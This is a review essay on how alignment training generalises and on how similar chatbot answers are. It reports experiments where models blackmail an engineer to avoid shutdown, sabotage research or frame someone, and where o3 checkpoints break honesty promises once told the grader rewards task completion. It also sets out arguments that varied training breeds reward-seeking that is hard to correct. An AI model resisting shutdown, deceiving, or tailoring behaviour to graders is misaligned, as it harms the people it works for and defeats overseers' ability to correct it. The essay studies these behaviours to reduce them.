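How well behaviour trained with SFT carries over can depend on what the examples contain, as Anthropic found when it tried to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, a model working as an office assistant learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it can blackmail him. In the other two, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option an average of 22% of the time across the three tests.

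In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried training the model on similar dilemmas. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of them, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined the unethical option, and fine-tuned the model on those. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%.

They then generated new responses under a system prompt that asked the assistant to think carefully about ethics and be open about uncertainty, and deleted that prompt before training. The assistant still declined, but now also tended to explain its values. Training on these responses worked far better.

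A third dataset was very different from the test. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. The assistant has no tools and no chance to do anything unethical itself.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, assistant declines and reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
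| The same, larger set | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows look equally good, but the models differed in a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to fix it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, though the two models differ in other ways too.

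The advice data also had the advantage that Claude had rewritten each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, its written account of how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. The test-like examples were not rewritten, so comparing the two datasets doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the new kind of prompt and how much from better responses.

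The first dataset may have produced a weak result because Claude Sonnet 4 already declined the unethical option 78% of the time. Transcripts of a model's usual behaviour may not teach it much.

Kutasov and colleagues also concluded that the earlier safety training had failed because nearly all of it consisted of chats without tools. In their account, when the model faced tools and a dramatic plot, it fell back on patterns from its pretraining data, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this account.

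Two of their other remedies suggest that training on material unlike the test prompts can narrow the gap. They trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. They also added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some reinforcement learning chats. Scores on the dilemmas then improved slightly faster, although the user's requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use.

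Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey thinks alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update is a statement of research plans and offers no experiment to support this judgement, but the team that published it investigates real incidents of unwanted behaviour by Claude.

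### Training on health conversations and testing elsewhere

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found much broader effects in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They wrote realistic conversations that put a model under pressure to be less honest, fair or open to correction, for example by inviting it to overstate a scientific conclusion. The conversations covered subjects including health, education, law and engineering, and the researchers rewarded the model according to how well it showed the relevant trait.

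These conversations made up a small fraction of an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run. The researchers compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and the same amount of reinforcement learning, but none of these conversations.

The model with the extra data did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which included tests for deception, cheating on tasks, harmful advice and medical errors. If the data had no effect and the benchmarks were independent, a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a million experiments. The true probability is higher because several benchmarks measure closely related behaviour. The number of wins also doesn't measure how large the improvements were.

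Two more runs tested transfer between subjects more strictly. In one, all the special conversations were about health, and the model still improved on tests of deception and cheating unrelated to health. In the other, the researchers removed health and science from the training conversations, and the model still improved on health questions graded with criteria written by physicians.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to undo the training with system prompts that asked for harmful behaviour. These prompts had less effect on the trained model than on the comparison model. Prompts that asked for helpful health answers improved both models about equally, so this training did not seem to cause the general loss of steerability that one-sided training on cultural values did.

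Fine-tuning on bad medical advice also did less damage to the trained model, particularly outside medicine. But the comparison model in this experiment had no reinforcement learning, so, as the researchers acknowledge, ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

OpenAI did not release its data, but Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the main experiment with their own in *Beneficial Trait RL*. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, for 100 steps of GRPO with 32 prompts per step. The model improved on subjects absent from the special conversations and on alignment benchmarks, and it became harder to push into bad behaviour. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

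### Why some training carries further

The training method probably doesn't explain the difference between the Anthropic and OpenAI results. Most of Anthropic's experiments used SFT and OpenAI's used reinforcement learning, but Kutasov and colleagues saw similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

The content of the training signal is a more likely explanation. Anthropic's first dataset only required the assistant to decline a particular kind of temptation. A model could fit those examples equally well by becoming more ethical or by learning to decline when a scenario has a shutdown, a rival and some compromising emails, but only becoming more ethical would help in the audit. OpenAI's reward depended on traits such as honesty, which the model had to show in many different situations, so a rule about one type of plot would have earned little reward.

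Even the health-only run was less narrow than it sounds. It covered one subject, but a conversation about symptoms can test honesty, humility and willingness to accept correction, which are useful in other subjects too. The health conversations were also a small part of a broad mixture of training tasks.

It is harder to compare how far the tests were from the training, because the studies have no common scale. Moving from Reddit posts to news articles changes the subject but keeps the task the same, while moving from chat advice to decisions with tools changes the task and possibly the character the model adopts. Some of OpenAI's 53 benchmarks are close to the training conversations and others are quite distant, so the total of 44 can't show how quickly the benefit fades with distance.

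A cleaner experiment would train two models on the same prompts, rewarding one for the right action and the other for the underlying trait. It would then give both models the same tests, using prompts very different from those in training.

SFT data can also pass on behaviour that nobody can find in it. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini trained with SFT but not reinforcement learning, including confusion about the current date and blackmail in the same kind of dilemma that Anthropic used. For some small sets of prompts, removing the prompts from the training data left both traits in place, while keeping the prompts but having a different model write the responses removed them.

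Engels and Nanda conclude that these two traits came largely from the model that wrote the examples, but they don't yet know which features of the text transmit the traits. This is partly encouraging for developers, because a teacher model that behaves well may pass on its good behaviour too. But deleting the bad examples, as OpenAI did with its goblins, is not guaranteed to work.

### How varied training could favour reward-seeking

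If models learn only narrow behaviour from narrow training, the natural response is to train them on more varied tasks. Some researchers expect this to have the unwelcome side effect of encouraging models to work out what the grader rewards, since that strategy can earn reward on every task and so becomes more useful as the tasks become more varied.

A model that does this is a reward-seeker. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. In a well-known example of reward hacking, a boat in a video game spins in circles to collect points. The program controlling the boat was not a reward-seeker, because it had no concept of a grader. A coding model, on the other hand, might consider faking a test result but write honest code because it reasons that the grader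 would probably notice. That model is seeking reward without reward hacking, and its motive could not be identified from the code alone.

A made-up example shows why variety could help a general strategy more than tricks that each work on only one task. Suppose that reinforcing the general strategy on one task also strengthens it on every other task by a tenth as much, while the tricks don't transfer at all. With one unit of training on a single task, the trick and the general strategy each gain one unit. If the same unit is spread evenly over 100 tasks, each trick gains 0.01 on its own task. On each task, the general strategy gains 0.01 directly and another 99 × 0.001 from the other tasks, for a total of 0.109, or about eleven times as much as the trick.

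*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that splits the change in how often a model shows a trait during reinforcement learning into separate, measurable training pressures. The framework predicts that, with total compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

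*Physics of RL* presents an earlier mathematical model that makes the assumptions behind this prediction easier to see. In this model, each answer a language model samples either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. Each kind of answer has some chance of success on each task, and that chance improves the more the language model uses that kind. Training makes the more successful kind more common, and part of each improvement carries over to similar tasks.

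With a single task, reward-seeking can take over if it works better than the direct approach from the start or if the model gets better at it quickly. Otherwise the direct approach catches up, and training no longer favours reward-seeking. With many tasks, reward-seeking can take over because it carries over from one task to another. In simulations, this could happen even when reward-seeking was very rare at the start, as long as the training was varied enough. The rarer it was, the more variety it needed, in a relationship close to a power law.

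This result assumes that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as direct skills do, and neither assumption is certain. One commenter on the post pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with reward. Another objected that the analysis leaves out the added burden of reasoning about the grader, which would count against reward-seeking if the language model still needed a separate skill for each task.

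The argument about variety therefore applies more widely than its best-known application. Varied training favours any strategy that transfers across tasks, including honesty if every grader rewards it. This could help explain OpenAI's 44 improvements, but a model that had learned to look for what graders like might also improve on the same benchmarks.

### Measuring sensitivity to the grader

Testing whether the grader or the developer has more influence on a model requires a case in which they favour different behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) created such cases by fine-tuning two copies of a model on matched sets of artificial documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set reversed the preferences. Both copies then faced the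 same task, and any difference in their behaviour showed which party had more influence.

The researchers conveyed the grader's preference through training documents instead of stating it in the prompt. This makes a capable model less likely to doubt the preference, or to recognize a test and choose the answer that looks best.

They applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run aimed at improving capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. It broke the promise this often:

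| Checkpoint | Documents imply that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents imply that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it had learned about its grader. The choice was often explicit in its written reasoning.

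One test with a moral theme might be unusual, so Højmark and colleagues also tested neutral matters of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints more often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the models' choices changed much less over the run. So the training seems to have increased the influence of graders in particular, and not just the model's tendency to act on what it reads.

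The method also gave sensible results on a model whose behaviour the researchers knew in advance. Documents about the grader shifted the behaviour of an ordinary copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points on average, and that of a copy trained to cheat on tests by 86 points.

Reward-seeking of this kind would be difficult to train away. Developers usually correct an unwanted behaviour by adding training cases in which it scores poorly, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will score well on the new cases too. Højmark and colleagues also cite Schoen and colleagues (2025), whose alignment training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. On prompts where a model detects no sign of a grader, its trained behaviour may not persist.

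None of this shows that variety was the cause. The o3 checkpoints differ in how much reinforcement learning they had, and Højmark and colleagues did not compare varied training with narrow training of the same length. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. A useful next test would be to apply the contrasting documents to OpenAI's model with beneficial traits. If that model has really learned honesty, its good behaviour should survive the change.

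The trend did not replicate when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the same method to public checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning to produce the effect, or its training tasks may have prompted less reasoning about a grader.

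## How diverse the answers of deployed chatbots are

Most people use finished products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Outsiders can't inspect how these models were trained, but they can compare their answers. Jiang and colleagues made the best-known comparison and call the sameness they found the "Artificial Hivemind".

### Similar answers within and between models

"Artificial Hivemind" sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended Infinity-Chat queries from more than 70 models, and reports results for 25 of them in detail. An embedding model then scored the similarity of pairs of responses, where 1 means the same meaning. For 79% of the combinations of model and query, the average similarity among the 50 responses was above 0.8. Randomly paired responses to different queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

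Sampling at a much higher temperature with min-p, a rule that drops unlikely tokens, made near-duplicates rarer, but 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which come from different companies, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page, which is less surprising because they have the same developer.

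Jiang and colleagues pooled the 1,250 responses to each query from the 25 models and picked out the 50 that were most alike. On average, these came from about eight models. All 50 would come from one model if every model had its own distinctive answers, while a random draw of 50 would include about 22 models. The models therefore overlap a good deal but are far from interchangeable.

### Why a similarity score needs a matched baseline

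Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that a similarity score of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. An embedding model will score two replies to "Write a metaphor involving time" as fairly similar even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief, because both are short, about time and in a chatbot's style. Responses to different queries have much less in common, so almost any two sensible answers to the same query will look similar by comparison.

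A matched baseline keeps the query the same and changes only the factor being studied, such as the idea or the kind of author. Suppose 60% of pairs of chatbot answers score above 0.8 for similarity. If 55% of pairs of human answers to the same queries also score that high, chatbots are hardly more repetitive than people, but if only 5% do, chatbots are missing most of the variety in human answers.

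Jiang and colleagues shared 43 open-weight models' responses to 50 of the queries with Schaeffer and colleagues, who used them to build a partial baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for pairs of responses that answered the same query with different ideas. They clustered the responses' embeddings to identify different ideas for all 50 queries. For 15 of the queries, they also had a language model, Claude Fable 5, label each response's main idea.

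| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different queries | about 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same query, different ideas (language model's labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same query, different ideas (embedding clusters) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same query, all pairs, min-p sampling (Jiang and colleagues) | – | 61.2% |

Much of the reported similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. But the original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. If all these percentages described one set of responses, at least 43% to 52% of the original pairs would have to express the same idea for 61.2% of them to pass 0.8. This is only a rough estimate, because the percentages come from different sets of models and queries.

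The new baseline may also understate how similar the answers are, because it consists of chatbot responses and so treats any style that chatbots share as normal. Measuring how much of the similarity is specific to language models would require human answers to the same queries. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small pilot set from crowd workers, but left it out because they suspected that language models had written most of it.

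They also asked 15 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors about 12 subjects. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, so on this measure newer models look about as repetitive as the ones Jiang and colleagues tested.

### One river and a long tail

The best-known figure in the original paper plots the 25 models' metaphors about time as points. Most cluster around "time is a river", and a smaller group compares time to a weaver.

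A two-dimensional plot can hide a lot of variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the plot with their own responses, the two dimensions captured only 25–41% of the variation in the embeddings. Clustering the full embeddings doesn't settle the number of groups either, because different methods found between 4 and 44 groups in responses from the 43 open-weight models.

Reading the metaphors is more informative. Claude Fable 5 labelled what each response compared time to:

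| Comparison | 750 new responses, 15 models | 2,150 original responses, 43 models |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

Sculptors appeared in 18.4% of the new responses, followed by many rarer metaphors, including fires, trains and glaciers. The shares can add up to more than 100% because some responses contain several metaphors.

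"Two clusters" was therefore a poor description, but the correction makes the models look more uniform, because a single metaphor dominates. Someone who asks for one metaphor will also see the less common ones less often than these figures suggest. In the new data, 132 responses offered several metaphors, and most of these came from five of the 15 models. Among the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river.

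Answers about time may be unusually uniform. Of the 12 subjects, time produced the least variety within a model and the third least across all models. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither paper measured how often people would choose that metaphor today.

The current version of the paper by Jiang and colleagues makes weaker claims than the version that Schaeffer and colleagues quote. The quoted version said the metaphors "form just two primary clusters", while the current caption describes "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection". The current version also says that the random pairs are "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence". On remedies, the quoted version called for solutions "at the model training level". The current one describes training as one part of a broader approach that also includes changes to how people sample from a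 model. (Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the prompt also raises measured diversity.)

Some of the criticism therefore no longer applies, but the paper still treats scores above 0.8 as evidence of mode collapse and still has no human answers for comparison.

### Comparisons with people

Other studies include human answers. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three creativity tests to 22 language models and 102 people. One test is to think of creative uses for an object such as a fork. Another is to produce a chain of words, each prompted by the one before, and the third is to list ten words that are as unrelated as possible.

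For the main comparison, they used seven models from seven developers, so that close relatives wouldn't inflate the similarity. The table gives the average embedding distance between different models' answers and between different people's, where a higher number means more variety:

| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Creative uses of an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
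| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models scored slightly higher than people for originality on two of the tests and slightly lower on the third. A person who sees one list of uses for a fork might find it inventive, and would notice the sameness only by comparing several lists.

To check whether the format of the answers explained the gap in diversity between models and people, Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses for the objects. The gap shrank but did not close (0.708 for models, 0.850 for people). Using a system prompt to tell the models to give bold, original answers and to offer $200 for the highest score raised their diversity from 0.459 to 0.576. Five Llama models differed from one another about as much as models from unrelated developers, so switching to a competitor's chatbot may add little variety.

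*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten answers per prompt and counted how many were different enough that a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 different answers out of ten and GPT-4o averaged 2.88.

Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts. Asked for the best car to buy in 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of the paper's sample answers. The researchers gave more varied answers than most of the leading models, even though they all worked or studied at the same institution and their answers probably varied less than those of people in general.

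It is less clear whether the chatbot should vary its answer. Each of those eight people would probably repeat their own choice if asked again. A chatbot that always recommends the RAV4 is as consistent as a person, but it gives everyone who asks the same recommendation.

Larger models in the same family often gave fewer distinct answers. Gemma 2 averaged 5.66 distinct answers with 2 billion parameters and 3.03 with 27 billion. Some of a small model's distinct answers could be bad, so the benchmark also scores novelty and quality together. The most varied model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, scored poorly on this combined measure, but the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored highest of all 20 models. So at least some of the variety in small models is useful.

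In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) collected short stories that people posted on Reddit in response to 44 writing prompts. Ten models from late 2025 and early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote two stories for each prompt. The researchers then compared stories in threes to determine which of two candidates had a plot closer to that of a reference story.

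When the reference and one candidate came from the same model, that candidate was the closer match to the reference 80–90% of the time for most models. When both came from people, the human candidate was the closer match only 30.8% of the time, so a person's story usually resembled a model's story more than it resembled another person's.

This makes sense if models write something like an average story. If human stories were points around a circle, the models' stories would be near the centre. A point on the circle is closer to the centre than to another random point on the circle two-thirds of the time. A model's story can therefore resemble most human stories fairly well, even though a collection of such stories varies much less than a collection of human stories.

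Most of these comparisons were automated. GPT-5 extracted themes, actions and outcomes from each story, and the method then compared their embeddings. It agreed with human annotators 82% of the time on a sample of 100 comparisons, and the annotators agreed with each other 86% of the time. The choice of human stories may exaggerate the gap, because each had at least 100 upvotes and Reddit users may reward unusual plots.

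A single chatbot answer can mention more themes than a person's even when the chatbot answers as a group are more alike. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and language-model answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The models' answers mentioned a median of four themes, compared with one for the human answers, but the average similarity was 0.535 among the models' answers and 0.347 among the human ones. The models' answers were also more than twice as long, which may account for some of both differences.

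### The range of factual claims

Variety matters for factual questions too, because a chatbot has to choose which facts to mention. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how many different claims 27 models made about 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall. They gave every model 200 differently worded requests about each topic, split the answers into about 70 million claims, and grouped claims that meant the same thing.

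They measure diversity with the same entropy-based count as in the earlier 16-sample example, so a score of 1,000 means the claims are as varied as 1,000 equally common ones. It takes a larger sample to find all the claims of a model that makes many rare ones, so the researchers cut the samples down until each covered a similar fraction of what its model would say.

By this measure, diversity rose between successive versions of Llama, Gemma and OpenAI's models, but not Qwen. The largest increases came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5. These results are compatible with the findings on repetition, because a model can mention more facts across 200 different requests and still give nearly the same answer each time it gets the same request.

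No model's answers were as diverse as the results of a basic web search, however. The first 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110 on average, 18.7% higher than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but GPT-5's score is actually 15.7% lower than Google's. Wright and colleagues regard the gap as a minimum because they did not always cut the search results down to match the models' samples.

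Larger models again gave less varied answers. Medium-sized models scored about 910 when they answered from memory. Small models scored about 219 points higher and large ones about 186 points lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more of their training text, which narrows what they say about a topic. The measure also counts false claims the same as true ones, so small models may score higher because they make more mistakes.

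Giving models passages from web pages raised their scores by about 657 points, from an average of about 940. The gain was larger for topics from countries whose search results were more varied, including the United States. On topics from five of eight other countries, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia significantly more than they matched Wikipedia in the local language. The claims did not match the local-language version significantly more for any of the eight.

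The comparison with search covers the claims that are available, which may differ from the claims people read. Few people open 40 web pages or ask a chatbot about the same topic in 200 ways. Someone who reads only the first search result could easily see fewer claims than someone who reads one long answer from GPT-5.

### Where the similarity comes from

None of these comparisons shows that reinforcement learning or preference tuning made the answers similar. The developers of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini have not released the base models behind them, so outsiders can't check how varied the base models' answers were before tuning. Jiang and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but the possibilities they mention include pretraining data, alignment and memorization.

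The similarity between different companies' models is especially hard to explain by tuning alone. Each company has its own preference data and reward models, and public reward models often differ in which words they score highest. If a model's most common answers all came from tuning, we might expect them to differ between companies.

Shared pretraining text is a likely reason that different companies' chatbots give similar answers. Suppose two companies train base models on much the same web pages, and each model compares time to a river in 40% of its answers to a prompt asking for a metaphor. The chance that both models use the river is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If each company's tuning then raises the river's share to 90%, that chance rises to 81%, although neither company has copied the other. In this invented case, tuning strengthens a preference that both models acquired in pretraining.

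Synthetic data is another possible source of similarity. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT models might share phrases about iPhone cases because DeepSeek-V3 trained on GPT-written text, or because both learned from the same advertisements. Test results may also differ from what users see, because researchers usually give every model the same bare prompt through a programming interface. In the finished product, a system prompt, earlier conversations and web search may also affect the answers. The goblin case showed how much a system prompt can change a model's style.

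Open models allow a more direct test. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions of it: Meta's Instruct model and three versions of Tulu 3, taken after SFT, after DPO, and after the final stage of reinforcement learning.

They first asked each model 1,500 times for a random integer from 0 to 10. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, and their answers were at least roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base model's. Of the four tuned models, the SFT version was the least uneven. But 7 was also the base model's most common answer, and people asked for a random number also tend to pick it. The preference therefore seems to begin in pretraining, and tuning makes it much stronger, as in the river example.

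Raising the temperature didn't fix this. Even when a tuned model's next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's, the numbers it generated were less evenly distributed, because the extra randomness mostly produced invalid answers.

When asked for ten numbers at once, all the models spread their answers more evenly, and three of the four tuned models with 70 billion parameters had a more even spread than the base model. This is partly because the tuned models avoided repeating numbers. Truly random sequences usually contain repeats, and only the base model produced about the right number of them. Someone who measured only the overall spread would conclude that tuning had made these models more random.

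West and Potts also had the models play games against an opponent that knew the probability of each move. In rock paper scissors, a model that chooses perfectly at random breaks even. In their version of hide and seek, such a model wins about 86% of rounds. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost by the 70-billion-parameter models:

| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
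|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu after reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In hide and seek, the model lost about 45 points during SFT, another 36 during DPO, and only about 3 during the final reinforcement learning stage. That stage used RLVR, so the result is little evidence of what RLHF would have done. Olmo 3's Instruct line showed a similar pattern on average.

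In the last test, people judged four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones, written by the base model and two of the tuned ones. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four subjects, but never the most pleasant one. The judges' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34 on average) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If annotators for preference data have similar tastes, reward models will learn to score pleasant poems higher and add little for originality. The contest had only five poems per model on each subject, so these correlations are uncertain.

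Comparisons with base models can be difficult. West and Potts sometimes had to word their instructions differently for the base model. Thennal D K and Hatzel left out Olmo 3's base model because it didn't write coherent stories or keep to the word limit, but they found that the SFT version's stories were less alike than those of the DPO and reinforcement learning versions. On reasoning questions, *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) found that base models gave more varied responses than their Instruct versions, but that wrong answers accounted for much of the variety.

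## Methods for preserving or restoring diversity

A developer who wants more varied answers can retrain the model, change the sampling settings, or change the prompt. Changing the prompt costs far less than retraining, and users can do it too.

### What temperature can and cannot do

The best-known sampling setting is the temperature, T. The software raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the likelier tokens, and a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution.

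Raising the sampling temperature makes unlikely words more likely whether or not they make sense, because it adjusts each word using only the word's probability. For example, if a tuned model has written "Time is a", it might give "river" a probability of 95% and "thief" 1%, with the remaining 4% split equally among 400 words that make no sense. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowers "river" to 52%, but "thief" rises only to 2.5%, while the senseless words together rise to 46%.

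In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) use a simple case to explain why lowering the temperature can improve quality while raising it often fails to widen a model's coverage. They conclude that changing the temperature works well in both directions only if developers have first trained the model for coverage.

Experiments suggest that raising the sampling temperature is not enough to restore diversity. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent random people, and it named more than 10% of them Astrid. Changing the temperature didn't solve the problem because quality dropped sharply. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that higher temperatures made a supervised model's stories worse and, past a certain point,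 stopped adding variety. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that sameness persists at high temperatures, which they attributed partly to the role markers that chat models use to format conversations.

In the Artificial Hivemind study, most response pairs remained very similar under min-p sampling, but min-p may be a poor test of how much sampling can increase diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues point to a reanalysis of human ratings that min-p's developers had collected. The reanalysis found no advantage for min-p over ordinary sampling in quality or diversity.

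### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling*, the paper that proposed typicality bias, also introduced a prompting method of the same name. The user asks for several responses instead of one, with a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The model might reply with one joke marked 0.35, another marked 0.25 and three more with lower numbers. The user or a program then picks a joke at random, weighted by those probabilities. A stronger version of the prompt in *Verbalized Sampling* tells the model to "sample at random from the tails of the distribution" and to keep every probability below 0.10.

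In a post about the method, Zhang, Yu and colleagues show Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all telling the same coffee joke. Their explanation is that annotators' taste for typical text makes the single most typical answer dominate, and that asking for a distribution gets around this. The most typical reply to "Tell me a joke" is one particular joke, but the most typical reply to a request for five jokes is a list of five different ones. (The probabilities in the list are text that the model writes, so they need not match its real ones.)

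In an independent test reported in *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had two small models write 30 responses to each of 200 prompts. Half the prompts were for stories and half were for continuations of book passages. They measured diversity as the average embedding distance multiplied by 100, and quality as a score out of 100 from AI judges.

| Model and task | Ordinary prompt: diversity, quality | Verbalized sampling: diversity, quality |
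|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, stories | 30.2, 36.1 | 42.1, 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, book passages | 18.5, 32.2 | 31.9, 33.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, stories | 29.9, 36.0 | 40.7, 40.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, book passages | 16.7, 28.1 | 31.6, 35.0 |

Both scores rose in all four cases. Xu and colleagues' training method reached about the same diversity with quality 5.7 to 8.7 points higher, though its model had trained on text from the same two collections. The method trains the model on several different good answers per prompt and adds random noise to its input, so that different noise leads to different answers.

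Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling seems to come from asking for a list of answers, and asking for their probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with simply asking for as many answers as possible. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, Llama 8B covered 92.4% of the possible answers with the simple request and 93.8% when it also had to give probabilities. For GPT-4o, adding probabilities reduced coverage from 92.8% to 87.2%. The original verbalized sampling prompt did worse than the simple request for both models, with coverage of 89.3% for Llama 8B and 77.6% for GPT-4o.

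### Whether prompting is enough

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". Their evidence is the experiment in which they suppressed the Think models' reasoning before the final answer. It shows that this one change at inference usually fails, but they did not test whether asking a model for varied answers would work.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether prompting could increase diversity. Before seeing any results, they chose five rewordings of the prompt "Write a metaphor about" a subject. One asked for a creative metaphor, and another told the model to avoid whatever most language models would write. They tried the prompts on 12 subjects and 15 recent models, with 50 samples for each combination. They measured diversity with three embedding-based measures, each applied within models, between models and to all responses together.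 Each rewording produced more diverse responses than the plain prompt in 80–92% of comparisons. The strongest, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, raised the effective number of dimensions over which one model's responses varied from 17.4 to 28.9.

It is uncertain whether the poet prompt increased the number of different ideas. An AI labeller put the effective number of ideas at 3.34 with the plain prompt and 3.99 with the poet prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. The most common idea's share of the responses that the labeller could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the share of responses it couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure whether the metaphors were any good.

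Springer and colleagues come closest to settling whether prompting can restore the diversity lost in tuning, because they compared prompted tuned models with base models. They generated stories with official pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. An AI judge labelled each story's genre, location, main character and five other attributes, and the researchers measured how varied the labels were. Asking a tuned model to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one conversation, raised the variety, but not to the base model's level.

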